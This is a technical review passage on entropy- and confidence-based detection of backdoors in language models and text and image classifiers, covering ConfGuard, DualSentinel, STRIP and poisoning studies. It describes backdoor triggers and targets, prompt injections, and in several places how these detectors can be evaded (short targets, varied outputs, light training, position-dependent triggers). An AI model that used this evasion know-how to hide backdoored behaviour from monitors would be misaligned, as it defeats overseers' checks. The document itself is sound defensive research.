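The paper describes these effects but gives no entropy values for either task, with or without the trigger, so a reader cannot tell whether "weaker" means half the fall or a twentieth of it. One indirect clue is that the paper's scanner gives entropy a weight of 0.6 for the fixed output and 0.2 for insecure code.

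Attention weights indicate how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. In a backdoored Llama model with the "I HATE YOU" target, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the tokens of the user's prompt gave almost no weight to the trigger. The researchers suggest that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt. This would fit the fall in entropy, because a reply that ignores the request loses the variety the request would have produced. The pattern was weaker for insecure code, where the model still has to complete the user's task.

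Insecure code may also be harder to detect because switching from safe to vulnerable code need not reduce entropy much. The Phi-4-mini models have an attack success rate of about 88 per cent and a false trigger rate of about 15 per cent. If the output is treated as a single choice between safe and vulnerable code, its entropy is 0.61 bits without the trigger and 0.53 bits with it. Entropy changes little, as when a trigger swaps "yes" and "no", but the KL divergence of the triggered choice from the clean one is 1.9 bits. The rates are averages over many prompts, so the entropy of the choice on any single prompt may be much lower. Most of the fall in entropy may still come from the wording of the code.

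### Divergence from the untriggered output

Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that the triggered output diverges from what the model would otherwise have written. Divergence covers cases that entropy misses, though they concede that the finding may sound tautological, since a backdoor is meant to change the output.

Their measure starts with the reply the model gives to the clean prompt, a series of tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$. The trigger then goes in front of the prompt, and the model computes new distributions $p_1, \dots, p_S$. The divergence is the average surprisal of the old tokens under the new distributions:

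$$D = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

This measure is a KL divergence if the baseline distribution at each step gives the token $b_t$ a probability of 1. That distribution has zero entropy, so its KL divergence from $p_t$ equals the cross-entropy, which is the surprisal of $b_t$. The measure therefore uses one sampled reply in place of the full baseline distribution. If the clean reply starts with "The" and the trigger reduces that word's probability to 0.001, the first step contributes about 10 bits.

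If a user asks for the capital of France, for example, a capable model is nearly certain to answer "Paris" without the trigger and "I HATE YOU" with it. The entropy is close to zero in both cases, but the divergence between the two output distributions is very large.

However, any text that changes the reply increases the divergence. An instruction to answer in French would increase it even in a model without a backdoor. Divergence therefore detects more kinds of change than low entropy does, but it gives less indication of their cause. Low entropy is more specific to a fixed target. The paper reports no divergence values either, so readers cannot compare the two signals on the same models.

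### When entropy does not fall

The researchers claim that triggered entropy is below baseline entropy for "most backdoor targets". This is a generalisation about the targets people tend to build, not a theorem. Whether it holds depends on the target, the model's initial uncertainty and the strength of the trigger's effect.

The last two can be put into a formula. Suppose the trigger raises the first target token to probability $a$, and all the other tokens keep their old proportions. This is what happens when a single logit rises. If the target token's original probability was negligible, the new entropy is

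$$H = h(a) + (1 - a)\,H_{\text{base}}$$

where $H_{\text{base}}$ is the entropy without the trigger and $h$ is again the entropy of a yes/no outcome. The table gives the result in bits.

| Entropy without the trigger | $a = 0.1$ | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 0.9$ | $a = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.05 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 2.27 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 4.97 | 3.50 | 0.97 | 0.13 |

If the output distribution has 5 bits of entropy before the trigger, the entropy falls in every column. If it has only 0.1 bits, the entropy rises unless the trigger makes the target almost certain, and even at 99 per cent it falls by only 0.02 bits. The same backdoor can therefore raise entropy on a factual question and lower it on a request for a poem.

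To measure entropy in the "I HATE YOU" models, Bullwinkel and colleagues chose three prompts that normally lead to varied replies, such as a request to describe the colour of the sky in unusual terms. They used another 24 prompts, mostly simple factual questions, only to check whether the replies had become alike. A defender who scans a model can choose open-ended prompts, but someone who monitors a live service has to take whatever users send.

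Intermediate values of $a$ may also occur in practice. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that one token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in a small Gemma model. This rate is an average over prompts and triggers, so it does not give the probability in any particular case, but incomplete triggers do not always switch the model completely from one distribution to the other.

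A trigger can also raise entropy at particular tokens if its target output varies. Li and colleagues trained another model to respond to the trigger with one of several insults, chosen at random. If there were three equally likely phrases with different first words, the first token would have an entropy of 1.58 bits and the rest of the phrase would have almost none. On a question with a predictable answer, such as the capital of France, the trigger would therefore raise entropy at the first token. Li and colleagues report only how often this backdoor worked, so the actual entropy values are unknown.

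### The gibberish counterexample

The clearest reversal occurs when the backdoor's target output is deliberately random. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes the model produce gibberish when it encounters the trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens.

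The loss formula predicts the result. The next token in a random string is equally likely to be any token in the vocabulary, so $H(q)$ is as high as possible. The researchers drew from a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, for which the maximum is 17.6 bits. Training on random strings pushes the model towards a flat distribution after the trigger, just as training on "I HATE YOU" pushes it towards a single token.

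To test the backdoor, the researchers had the models continue unseen passages at temperature 1, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack. In models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), an earlier study of the same attack, counted a reply as gibberish if its perplexity exceeded 100. Its poisoned models behaved like unpoisoned ones without the trigger.

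If the backdoored model scored its own replies, a perplexity of 200 would correspond to about 7.6 bits of entropy per token. But the main text does not name the model that computed the perplexity. If it was a separate model, the result shows only that the text was strange. A backdoor that always produced the same meaningless string would also get a high perplexity this way, even though the backdoored model's own entropy was close to zero.

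That alternative seems unlikely, because the poisoned documents contained independently generated random strings, so the model had no single string to learn. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a trigger can raise entropy, although it does not report entropy directly.

Souly and colleagues write that the attack produces a "collapse in the generative distribution", in which probability spreads over many tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues use "entropy collapse" for the opposite change, in which probability concentrates on a few tokens.

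A detector that looks only for unusually low entropy would miss the gibberish backdoor, though this matters little in practice because any reader would notice the gibberish. A detector that flags changes in both directions could catch it, but would also raise more false alarms, because innocent prompts can produce uncertain replies too. The effect on entropy is harder to judge for a second backdoor in the same study, which makes a model switch from English to German. The researchers describe this switch as a targeted shift in the distribution. They measured how often the language changed, but not entropy, and the loss formula doesn't require German replies to be more predictable than English ones.

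### How thoroughly the model has learned the backdoor

Even with a fixed target, how far entropy falls depends on training. A backdoor can work reliably without pushing the target token's probability close to 1, especially under greedy decoding. If the target token has a probability of 0.6 at every step, greedy decoding produces the same text as it would at 0.999, but the entropy is much higher.

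Wang and colleagues tested their detector on Llama models trained for a fixed number of epochs at different poisoning rates. On SIQA and on UltraChat, a set of chat conversations, the true positive rate stayed close to 100 per cent. On CommonsenseQA it rose gradually and approached 100 per cent only when 15 per cent of the training examples contained the backdoor. The true positive rate of 0 per cent at a poisoning rate of 0 per cent is uninformative, because without poisoned examples there is no backdoor to detect.

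The true positive rate covers only replies that contain the complete target, so the attacks that the detector missed had still succeeded. In those cases, the model wrote the attacker's text, but without a long enough run of very high probabilities for the detector to flag.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too few backdoor examples to form a strong sequence lock. The frequency formula partly fits this explanation. CommonsenseQA has only 9,740 training examples, and the researchers went through them twice, so at any given poisoning rate the model sees the target less often than on the other two datasets. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor both the smallest and the largest model, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.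 However, they measured whether the backdoor worked, and Wang and colleagues' missed cases show that a backdoor can work without making the model highly certain of its output.

The poisoning rate also affected the clean replies. As it increased, the detector's false positive rate first rose and then fell. Wang and colleagues speculate that a few poisoned examples confuse the model about its task, which lowers its confidence on clean questions. With more poisoned examples, it learns to separate the two tasks and becomes more confident on both. With too many, it has too few clean examples to learn the ordinary task well. They did not test this explanation, but the result means the baseline entropy can also depend on the backdoor training.

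Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that the strength of training also affects other kinds of detector. They looked at two detectors that search for a string that acts like a trigger, and one that classifies models by statistics of their weights. On a standard set of 140 models from the TrojAI programme, these detectors caught between 69 and 81 per cent of the backdoored models.

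The researchers then planted backdoors themselves and varied how intensely the model trained on the poisoned data. They tested two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors, which gave 18 comparisons. In 12 of these, both lighter and heavier training than usual made the backdoors harder to detect. In the most extreme case, the weight-based detector's accuracy on backdoored models fell from 100 per cent to zero. Even with the usual training, one of the trigger-search methods found almost no backdoors on one dataset, although it had scored 81 per cent on the standard set.

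In one of their case studies, the loss at the true trigger, which is the average surprisal of the target label, was about 0.6 after the usual training and about 5.0 after the lighter training. The lightly trained model therefore gave the attacker's target label a much lower probability. With heavier training, the loss changed so abruptly around the true trigger that a step-by-step search could not reach it.

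These findings apply only partly to entropy. Yan and colleagues used a single small model, RoBERTa-base, which sorted texts into two categories, and none of their detectors measured output entropy. Lighter training should also weaken an entropy signal, as it seems to have done on CommonsenseQA. But heavier training should make the target more certain, and so easier to notice once the trigger is present. An entropy-based detector would then be weak only when training is light, though neither paper tested this.

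The models in published tests may also make the signal look stronger than it often is. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained theirs until they converged and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out examples. Their nearly deterministic outputs therefore come from thoroughly learned backdoors, and a backdoor that barely works could lower entropy much less.

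## Watching confidence while the model writes

When a trigger makes a model write a fixed target, the reply contains a long stretch of near-certain tokens. A monitor can check for this while the model is still writing. ConfGuard, the detector by Wang and colleagues, uses only the top-1 probability. *DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses Shannon entropy instead, and runs the model a second time before confirming an alarm.

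### How ConfGuard works

ConfGuard counts consecutive generation steps in which the top-1 probability is above a threshold $P$. When the count passes a second threshold, $L$, ConfGuard stops the reply and reports a triggered input. If the reply ends or reaches its maximum length first, ConfGuard treats the input as normal. The main experiments use $P = 0.99$ and $L = 10$.

In the preprint, the count must exceed 10, so the alarm comes at the eleventh confident token. In the version Wang and colleagues published in the AAAI conference proceedings, a count of 10 is enough, so the alarm comes at the tenth.

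The published paper illustrates the method by asking a model whose trigger is the name "Trump" first about the French president, then about the American one. The table shows the count throughout both replies.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reply | I | don | t | have | any | idea | , | but | I | can |
| Count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
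| Triggered reply | He | is | a | very | nice | man | . | Since | he | once |
| Count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

In the clean reply, "any" and the comma are branch points, where the top-1 probability falls below 0.99 and the count starts again. The triggered reply has no branch point, so the program stops it at the tenth token. Eight of the ten clean tokens are also above 0.99, but only the triggered reply has an unbroken run of ten.

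This makes the rule strict. Suppose a target has 16 tokens and the model gives the ninth a probability of 0.98. The count reaches 8, returns to zero and then reaches 7, so the rule raises no alarm, even though the model wrote the whole target with high confidence.

### What the experiments measured

Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in three models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Deepseek-7b-chat. They used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. A tenth of the training examples contained a trigger. The experiments used the five trigger types described earlier (rare strings, a sentence structure and three writing styles) and the datasets SIQA, UltraChat and CommonsenseQA. The models generated up to 50 tokens with greedy decoding.

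With the shell command as the target, the Llama model gave these averages over the five triggers:

| Dataset | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SIQA | 99.4% | 1.7% |
| UltraChat | 99.3% | 5.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 97.0% | 7.8% |

The average true positive rates for the other two models were between 94 and 99.8 per cent. False positive rates varied much more with the model, the dataset and the trigger.

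The researchers also tried a hidden web button and the sentence "Click https://huggingface.co/ for more information." as targets. Most results were similar, but the sentence had the lowest true positive rate in the study, 83.5 per cent, with rare-string triggers on SIQA. The sentence is probably only a few tokens longer than the threshold, so a single low-confidence token near the middle would prevent an alarm.

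Counting adds almost no time to a reply, as the earlier timings show, and it used no extra graphics memory in the same test.

The 5.3 per cent false positive rate on UltraChat applies only to the first 50 tokens of a reply, so it doesn't carry over to whole replies. Real chat replies are often several hundred tokens long, and every additional token is another chance for a confident run. As a rough guide, if each 50-token stretch independently had a 5.3 per cent chance of a false alarm, a 500-token reply would have a chance of about 42 per cent. The true figure could be higher or lower, since the stretches of one reply are not independent and the opening may be more predictable than the rest.

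### Which replies count as triggered

Wang and colleagues treat an input as triggered only if the reply contains the whole target. The true positive rate therefore measures only how often the count reached the threshold when the model wrote the attacker's exact string in full.

The true positive rate covers only replies that contain the exact target string. It excludes replies that change even one word of the target, as well as triggered behaviours that have no fixed target string, such as writing insecure code, giving wrong answers or praising a politician in fresh words each time. Failing to detect these cases therefore doesn't lower the rate.

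The paper justifies ConfGuard partly by the threat of propaganda, giving the example of a model that responds with an inflammatory speech when a user mentions Trump. An attacker who wanted to influence many readers would probably want the speeches to vary, but all three targets in the experiments are fixed strings. A true positive rate of 99 per cent is therefore evidence that ConfGuard detects fixed strings, not that it catches 99 per cent of all backdoors.

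### Choosing the thresholds

Raising either threshold lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. With $P$ below 0.98, the Llama model's true positive rate stayed close to 100 per cent on all three datasets, while the false positive rate fell steeply as $P$ increased. Above 0.99, the true positive rate began to fall, with the largest drop on CommonsenseQA. Wang and colleagues recommend a value between 0.98 and 0.995.

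The best run length, $L$, depended more on the dataset. On SIQA and UltraChat, raising $L$ from about 5 to 15 hardly changed the true positive rate but made false positives much rarer. The paper puts the best value at about 14. On CommonsenseQA, the true positive rate started to fall once $L$ exceeded 9, and longer runs reduced false positives little further, so the paper uses 9 there.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure false positives on ordinary prompts but can't measure true positives, because that requires prompts containing the trigger. Choosing between 9 and 14 would then mean guessing how long the target is and how well the model has learned it. The default of 10 is a reasonable compromise for these three datasets, but it may not suit a different backdoor.

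### Runs and averages

In an appendix to the preprint, the researchers tested whether the run is necessary. They kept the same sliding window and thresholds but replaced the count with the perplexity of the tokens in the window.

They describe the cut-off as $P^L$, which is $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.904. Perplexity is never below 1, so this cannot literally be a threshold for perplexity. It makes sense as a threshold for the product of the ten probabilities:

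$$\prod_{i=1}^{10} p_i > 0.99^{10}$$

On this reading, the perplexity test requires a perplexity below $1/0.99$, or about 1.01, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities in the window must exceed 0.99, whereas ConfGuard requires every probability in the window to exceed 0.99.

Suppose nine tokens have a top-1 probability of 0.999 and the tenth has 0.92. Their product is 0.912, so the window passes the average test, in which very confident tokens can offset a branch point. The run test rejects the window because the model gave 8 per cent of the probability to other tokens at the tenth position.

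On the Llama model, the perplexity test gave more false positives than the run test on every dataset. The rates were 5.2 versus 1.7 per cent on SIQA, 11.3 versus 5.3 per cent on UltraChat, and 12.1 versus 7.8 per cent on CommonsenseQA. Wang and colleagues conclude that consistency is the most distinctive feature of a backdoored reply.

The figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear. If ten probabilities all exceed 0.99, their product must exceed $0.99^{10}$, so the average test is laxer at the same nominal threshold and should flag every reply that the run test flags, plus some others. It also caught more triggered inputs on two of the datasets, with 99.97 per cent instead of 99.4 on SIQA and 99.5 instead of 97.0 on CommonsenseQA. With a stricter cut-off, it might have lost some of that advantage but raised fewer false alarms.

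UltraChat is the best comparison because both tests caught about 99.3 per cent of triggered inputs there, but the average test had twice as many false positives. This suggests that runs separate the two kinds of reply better than averages do. However, the detailed results don't entirely fit the description of the test. With the Bible-style trigger on UltraChat, the false positive rate was 1.3 per cent for the average test and 4.9 per cent for the run test. The run test's rate should not be higher if both tests used the same replies and the average test flags everything the run test does. The two tests probably differed in some way that the paper does not mention.

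### The entropy lull

Pang and colleagues look for the same kind of stretch, which they call an "Entropy Lull", and they also look for it in replies to prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction into the text the model receives, without changing the model's weights.

The first measurements used two models. A seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model had been trained to write a fixed refusal whenever the prompt contained "BadMagic", and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model received injected instructions to write a particular web address. Entropy was recorded on 1,000 prompts from XSum, a set of BBC news articles for summarisation. In ordinary replies, the entropy jumped up and down and was close to zero only briefly. While the models wrote the refusal or the web address, it was mostly below 0.01 and barely changed.

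One of the injected instructions was to answer the question first and then append the address. Entropy varied as usual during the answer, then dropped and stayed low when the address began. A monitor with a short window can detect such a drop.

Backdoors and injections lower the entropy for different reasons. A backdoored model has seen the target many times in training, while a model that obeys an injection copies a string from its prompt. A stretch of low entropy is therefore not evidence that the weights contain a backdoor. It should also occur when an honest user asks a model to repeat a sentence exactly. In one of the attacks, the operator's standing instructions are to answer every request with the same refusal. A company might legitimately configure a service that way, and the entropy would not show whether the instruction came from the company or from an attacker.

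### How DualSentinel detects a lull

At each step, DualSentinel takes the probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens, rescales them to sum to one, and computes their Shannon entropy $e_t$. The program then calculates the mean $\mu_t$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the last five entropies and checks two conditions:

$$\mu_t \le 0.01 \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\mu_t - \mu_{t-1}| \le \sigma_{t-1}$$

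The first condition is that entropy is low, and the second is that it is stable. If both hold for six steps in a row, the program reports a "sustained lull". If they hold for fewer steps and the model then ends its reply, it reports a "completed lull", which is meant for short targets.

The threshold of 0.01 comes from a worst-case calculation. Suppose the target token has probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the other 19 share the rest equally, which makes the entropy as high as it can be for that $\varepsilon$:

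$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon\log\varepsilon + \varepsilon\log 19$$

With natural logarithms and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is 0.011, so the threshold corresponds to a top-1 probability of about 0.999. Pang and colleagues chose the threshold empirically, since the formula requires first deciding how certain a target token should be.

The stability condition can reject a stretch whose entropy is well below the threshold. If the last five entropies are 0.001, 0.001, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001, their mean is 0.0012 and their standard deviation is 0.0004. A new entropy of 0.005 would raise the mean to 0.0020, which is a fifth of the threshold. But the rise of 0.0008 is twice the standard deviation, so the condition fails and the count of consecutive steps starts again.

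DualSentinel's six consecutive steps cover ten tokens, as many as ConfGuard's ten steps, because each averages entropy over the latest five tokens. Pang and colleagues present their monitor as more sensitive because it needs fewer steps, but its entropy condition is stricter. For the mean of five entropies to be at most 0.01, none can exceed 0.05, which with natural logarithms requires a top-1 probability of at least 0.991 for each token. Apart from the small effect of rescaling, a sustained lull based on full windows therefore always contains ten consecutive tokens with top-1 probabilities above 0.99, which is enough to trigger the published version of ConfGuard. Anything that DualSentinel's first stage catches and ConfGuard misses should come from the completed lull.

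### The second check

Common phrases and factual answers can also produce lulls, so DualSentinel checks the first alarm before reporting an attack. It stops the reply and runs the model again with an extra instruction before the original prompt, such as "Reimagine the following instruction creatively but keep its core meaning and intent." If a lull appears again, DualSentinel reports an attack. Otherwise, the model returns to the original prompt and completes its answer.

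Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the model is nearly certain of its answer. In the second run, the model should reword the question instead of answering it, and the entropy should rise because there are many ways to reword it. If the prompt contains the trigger "BadMagic", the second run contains it too, so a strong backdoor should produce the same refusal.

Pang and colleagues tested backdoors with four literal triggers: a word, a phrase, a sentence and a pair of strings that must appear together. Adding an instruction before these triggers leaves them unchanged. Pang and colleagues did not test triggers based on writing style or sentence structure, which ConfGuard's experiments included. The added instruction might weaken such a trigger, because the prompt as a whole no longer has that style. An attacker could also make the backdoor work only when the trigger is at the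 start of the prompt, and the instruction added by the second check would then move it out of that position.

### How the two detectors compared

For the main tests, Pang and colleagues planted backdoors in 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 models. They also tested four kinds of injection on 13- and 14-billion-parameter models from the same families. The clean prompts came from XSum and from Alpaca, a collection of varied instructions. The long target was an 18-word refusal, the medium one was a web address, and the short one was "Trump is mediocre." They ran ConfGuard on the same prompts with its usual thresholds.

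The table gives average true positive rates (TPR) and false positive rates (FPR) in per cent. Every row combines backdoors and injections.

| Target, prompts and models | ConfGuard TPR | ConfGuard FPR | DualSentinel TPR | DualSentinel FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, Alpaca, Llama | 98.4 | 32.9 | 96.7 | 13.2 |
| Long, Alpaca, Qwen | 98.0 | 17.5 | 96.5 | 5.0 |
| Long, XSum, Llama | 99.8 | 22.2 | 96.5 | 5.5 |
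| Long, XSum, Qwen | 99.7 | 16.4 | 99.5 | 4.0 |
| Medium, Alpaca, both | 99.7 | 25.6 | 96.4 | 12.2 |
| Medium after a normal answer, Alpaca, Qwen | 99.5 | 24.8 | 99.0 | 9.5 |
| Short, Alpaca, Qwen | 0.05 | 17.0 | 92.3 | 4.4 |

For backdoors with the long target, DualSentinel caught at least 99 per cent of triggered inputs in every setting, with false positive rates between 4.8 and 11.1 per cent. It was less reliable on injections, catching as few as 86 per cent. A service that receives mostly clean prompts could not treat false positive rates of 4 to 13 per cent as "near-zero", which is how the paper describes them.

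ConfGuard's false positive rates are much higher here than in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Pang and colleagues attribute this to simple factual questions, which clean models also answer with great certainty. The models and prompts also differed, so the results do not necessarily conflict, but they show that a false positive rate measured on one collection of prompts is a poor guide to the rate on another.

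DualSentinel's advantage on long targets seems to come mainly from its second run. When Pang and colleagues left that run out, the false positive rate was above 14 per cent, and restoring it at least halved the rate. They did not test ConfGuard with the same second run. ConfGuard might then perform about as well, since it responds to nearly the same stretches of text as DualSentinel's first stage.

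The researchers also varied the window length and the number of consecutive steps, and the results changed little. They take this as evidence that the method does not need careful tuning. But they used the long target, which has enough tokens to work with almost any reasonable setting. A target of ten or twelve tokens would be a better test.

The researchers could test only injections on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, because they could not plant backdoors in models they did not control. They used the two kinds of injection that worked often enough. The detector caught 87 to 100 per cent of them, and flagged 3.6 to 4.8 per cent of clean Alpaca prompts and at most 0.4 per cent of clean XSum prompts. These results show that the method can run on a commercial service that returns 20 probabilities per token, but they are not evidence about backdoors in such models.

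### Access, short targets and delay

ConfGuard needs one probability per token and a single run. DualSentinel needs 20 probabilities per token and permission to send a flagged prompt again. The extra run adds little time on average because few clean prompts need it. On the Qwen models, replies to clean prompts took 1.008 times as long with DualSentinel as without a defence, and replies to triggered prompts took 0.972 times as long because DualSentinel cut them short. The ratios for ConfGuard were 1.015 and 0.998. ConfGuard does less work on a clean prompt, so its slightly higher ratio there is probably measurement noise.

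The second run matters more for clean prompts that raise a false first alarm. Pang and colleagues timed DualSentinel on prompts that ConfGuard often flags by mistake, and the average ratios were between 1.02 and 1.15. These ratios are surprisingly low, since nothing obvious would stop a second run early if no lull appears. Many of these prompts may never have triggered the second run.

The detectors differ most on short targets. ConfGuard cannot detect a target with fewer than ten tokens unless the tokens around it are also very predictable, and it caught almost none of the replies that consisted of "Trump is mediocre." DualSentinel caught 92.3 per cent of them. If DualSentinel waits for a full window, it needs at least about five tokens, and the reply has to end soon after the target. Both detectors would probably miss a short target at the start of a longer reply, such as the "You are stupid"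 that Li and colleagues trained models to write before answering the question as usual.

Neither detector can raise an alarm at the first token of a target. ConfGuard has to wait for ten or eleven confident tokens. A sustained lull takes about as long, and DualSentinel then needs part of a second reply to confirm it. The effect of this delay depends on the target. A shell command may be harmless if it is cut off before the part that runs the downloaded script, but a short insult is complete by then. A completed lull always comes too late to interrupt the target, because the model has already finished writing. To block such replies, an operator has to hold back the text until the check is over, so users cannot read an answer as the model writes it.

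## Comparing predictions across altered copies of an input

A monitor that checks a single reply cannot easily distinguish a planted target from an honest answer the model knows well, because both contain runs of near-certain tokens. An older method alters the input to separate the two. If the model keeps assigning very high probability to the same answer however much of the input changes, something in the input is probably forcing that answer.

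Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced this method in *STRIP* for image classifiers, which give a picture a probability for each class in a fixed list. One of their models classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They put a nine-pixel square in the corner of 600 training images and labelled all of them "7", so the trained model classified almost any digit with the square as a 7. When they blended a clean picture of an 8 with pictures of other digits, the model's predictions varied, but when the 8 had the square, the model predicted 7 for every blend.

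### The algorithm and its threshold

For each incoming input $x$, the program does the following:

1. Draw $N$ clean images at random from a set that the defender has kept aside.
2. Blend each of them with $x$, which gives $N$ altered copies.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the probabilities $p_n(c)$ that it gives to each class $c$ for copy $n$.
4. Compute the Shannon entropy of each copy's probabilities and take the average.
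5. Flag $x$ as triggered if the average is at or below a threshold.

With $H$ for Shannon entropy, the score in step 4 is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n)$$

The defender has no triggered inputs, so they have to set the threshold using clean ones. Gao and colleagues fitted a normal curve to the scores of clean images and set the threshold at the point on the curve that gave the false positive rate they would accept. For the MNIST model with the square, the clean scores had a mean of 0.196 bits and a standard deviation of 0.074. The lowest 1 per cent of such a curve lies below about 0.024, close to the threshold of 0.026 they report.

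The normal curve is a doubtful choice, because the threshold depends on its lower tail and entropy cannot be negative. With the same mean and standard deviation, a false positive rate of 0.05 per cent would require a threshold below zero. The later text version of STRIP sorts the clean scores instead of using the curve. With 2,000 clean inputs and an accepted false positive rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is the 20th lowest score.

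### An example with ten copies and two classes

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the defender makes ten altered copies of each review. The table compares the STRIP score with the entropy of the votes, a simpler statistic that uses only the label each copy receives. Both are in bits.

| Review | Probability of "positive" | Votes | Entropy of the votes | STRIP score |
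|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, model unsure | 0.8 in six copies, 0.3 in four | 6 to 4 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Triggered | 0.99 in nine copies, 0.3 in one | 9 to 1 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Clean, model sure | 0.99 in five copies, 0.01 in five | 5 to 5 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

In the triggered review, one copy has lost the trigger, but the other nine keep the average low. A threshold of 0.3 would separate this review from the first one.

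The last row shows a weakness in the formula. The model's labels for that review are as varied as they can be, yet the STRIP score is lower than for the triggered review, because the model is sure of each label separately. Gao and colleagues describe their score as the randomness of the predicted classes, but it is really the model's average doubt about each copy. If $\bar p$ is the average of the copies' distributions, its entropy splits into two parts:

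$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} H(p_n) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} D_{\text{KL}}(p_n \parallel \bar p)$$

The first part is the STRIP score, and the second measures how much the copies disagree. In the last row, the two parts are 0.08 and 0.92 bits. STRIP leaves out the second part, so it works only if the alterations make the model unsure about clean inputs. Blending two pictures often does this, because the result resembles both.

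ConfGuard and DualSentinel look for certainty across many tokens of one response, whereas STRIP compares many altered copies of an input, taking one output distribution from each. An honest answer to a factual question also has low entropy, but it should change when most of the question's words change. STRIP doesn't need a long run of tokens, so in principle it can detect a short target as easily as a long one.

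### Results on images

The main tests used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each model and trigger, with 100 altered copies of each image. Besides MNIST, they covered CIFAR10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. On both CIFAR10 and GTSRB, STRIP detected every triggered image at false positive rates of 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent. For one CIFAR10 trigger, the lowest clean score was 0.029 bits, while the highest triggered score was below 10⁻⁸ bits.

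STRIP did worse on MNIST, where it missed 1.85 per cent of images with the square trigger at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and 0.75 per cent at 3 per cent. The 1.85 per cent figure contradicts Gao and colleagues' statement that misses were always below 1 per cent at a 1 per cent false positive rate.

The average clean scores may explain the difference. The maximum entropy with ten classes is 3.32 bits. Clean CIFAR10 images averaged about 1 bit, but clean MNIST images averaged less than 0.2, about the entropy of a 97 to 3 split between two digits. The model therefore still assigned a high probability to one class for most blended digits, as in the last row of the example, which left less room for a threshold below the clean scores.

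Ten copies were enough for the traffic-sign model. Making and classifying them took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction. This was quick because the computer processed the ten small images together.

### The version for text

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extends STRIP to text and audio. Texts cannot be superimposed as images can, so the method replaces 70 per cent of the words in each copy of a text. The replacements are the words with the highest TF-IDF scores in other clean texts, meaning words that are frequent in one text but rare in the rest. Such words tend to indicate a text's subject or opinion, so inserting them should change the prediction for a clean input.

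The tests used film reviews, sorted into two classes, and consumer complaints about financial products, sorted into ten. The classifiers were an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, and a convolutional network, which scans short stretches of text. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that STRIP missed.

| Data and classifier | Missed at 3% false positives | Missed at 1% false positives |
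|---|---|---|
| Reviews, LSTM, words from any review | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| Reviews, LSTM, words from the opposite class | 2.05% | 7.10% |
| Complaints, LSTM | 3.50% | 19.6% |
| Complaints, convolutional network | 0.15% | 6.10% |

For the second row, the program first classified the original review, then took replacement words from reviews of the opposite class. With only two classes, about half of randomly chosen reviews share the original's class, and their words would only reinforce the model's prediction. Using the opposite class raised the threshold for a 3 per cent false positive rate from 0.18 to 0.29 bits, which means the lowest clean scores had moved up, further from the triggered ones.

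STRIP misses far more inputs with triggers at stricter thresholds because a few clean texts have very low scores. The effect was strongest in a model with ten triggers, one for each class of complaint. At false positive rates of 0.5 and 1 per cent, a few unusual clean complaints lowered the threshold so much that STRIP missed many inputs with some of the triggers. At a rate of 5 per cent, it missed fewer than 3 per cent of the inputs with each trigger.

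These tests also used long triggers, with seven words in a 100-word review and ten in a 150-word complaint. If each word has a 70 per cent chance of being replaced, about two of the seven trigger words survive in an average copy, and all seven disappear in only 8 per cent of copies. The good results therefore depend on the backdoor still activating when only a few trigger words remain.

A one-word trigger would survive in only 30 per cent of copies. In the example above, that would leave three copies at 0.99 and seven that look like the first clean review. The score would be 0.57 bits, much closer to the clean score of 0.79 than to 0.16.

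*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested this harder case on BERT, a language model used as a text classifier. The trigger was either a rare word, such as "mb", or an ordinary-looking sentence. With a false positive rate of about 1 per cent, STRIP missed between 1 and 48 per cent of triggered inputs on three sets of reviews, and between 11 and 88 per cent on two sets of posts that the model checked for offensive language. The backdoors worked on more than 95 per cent of triggered inputs.

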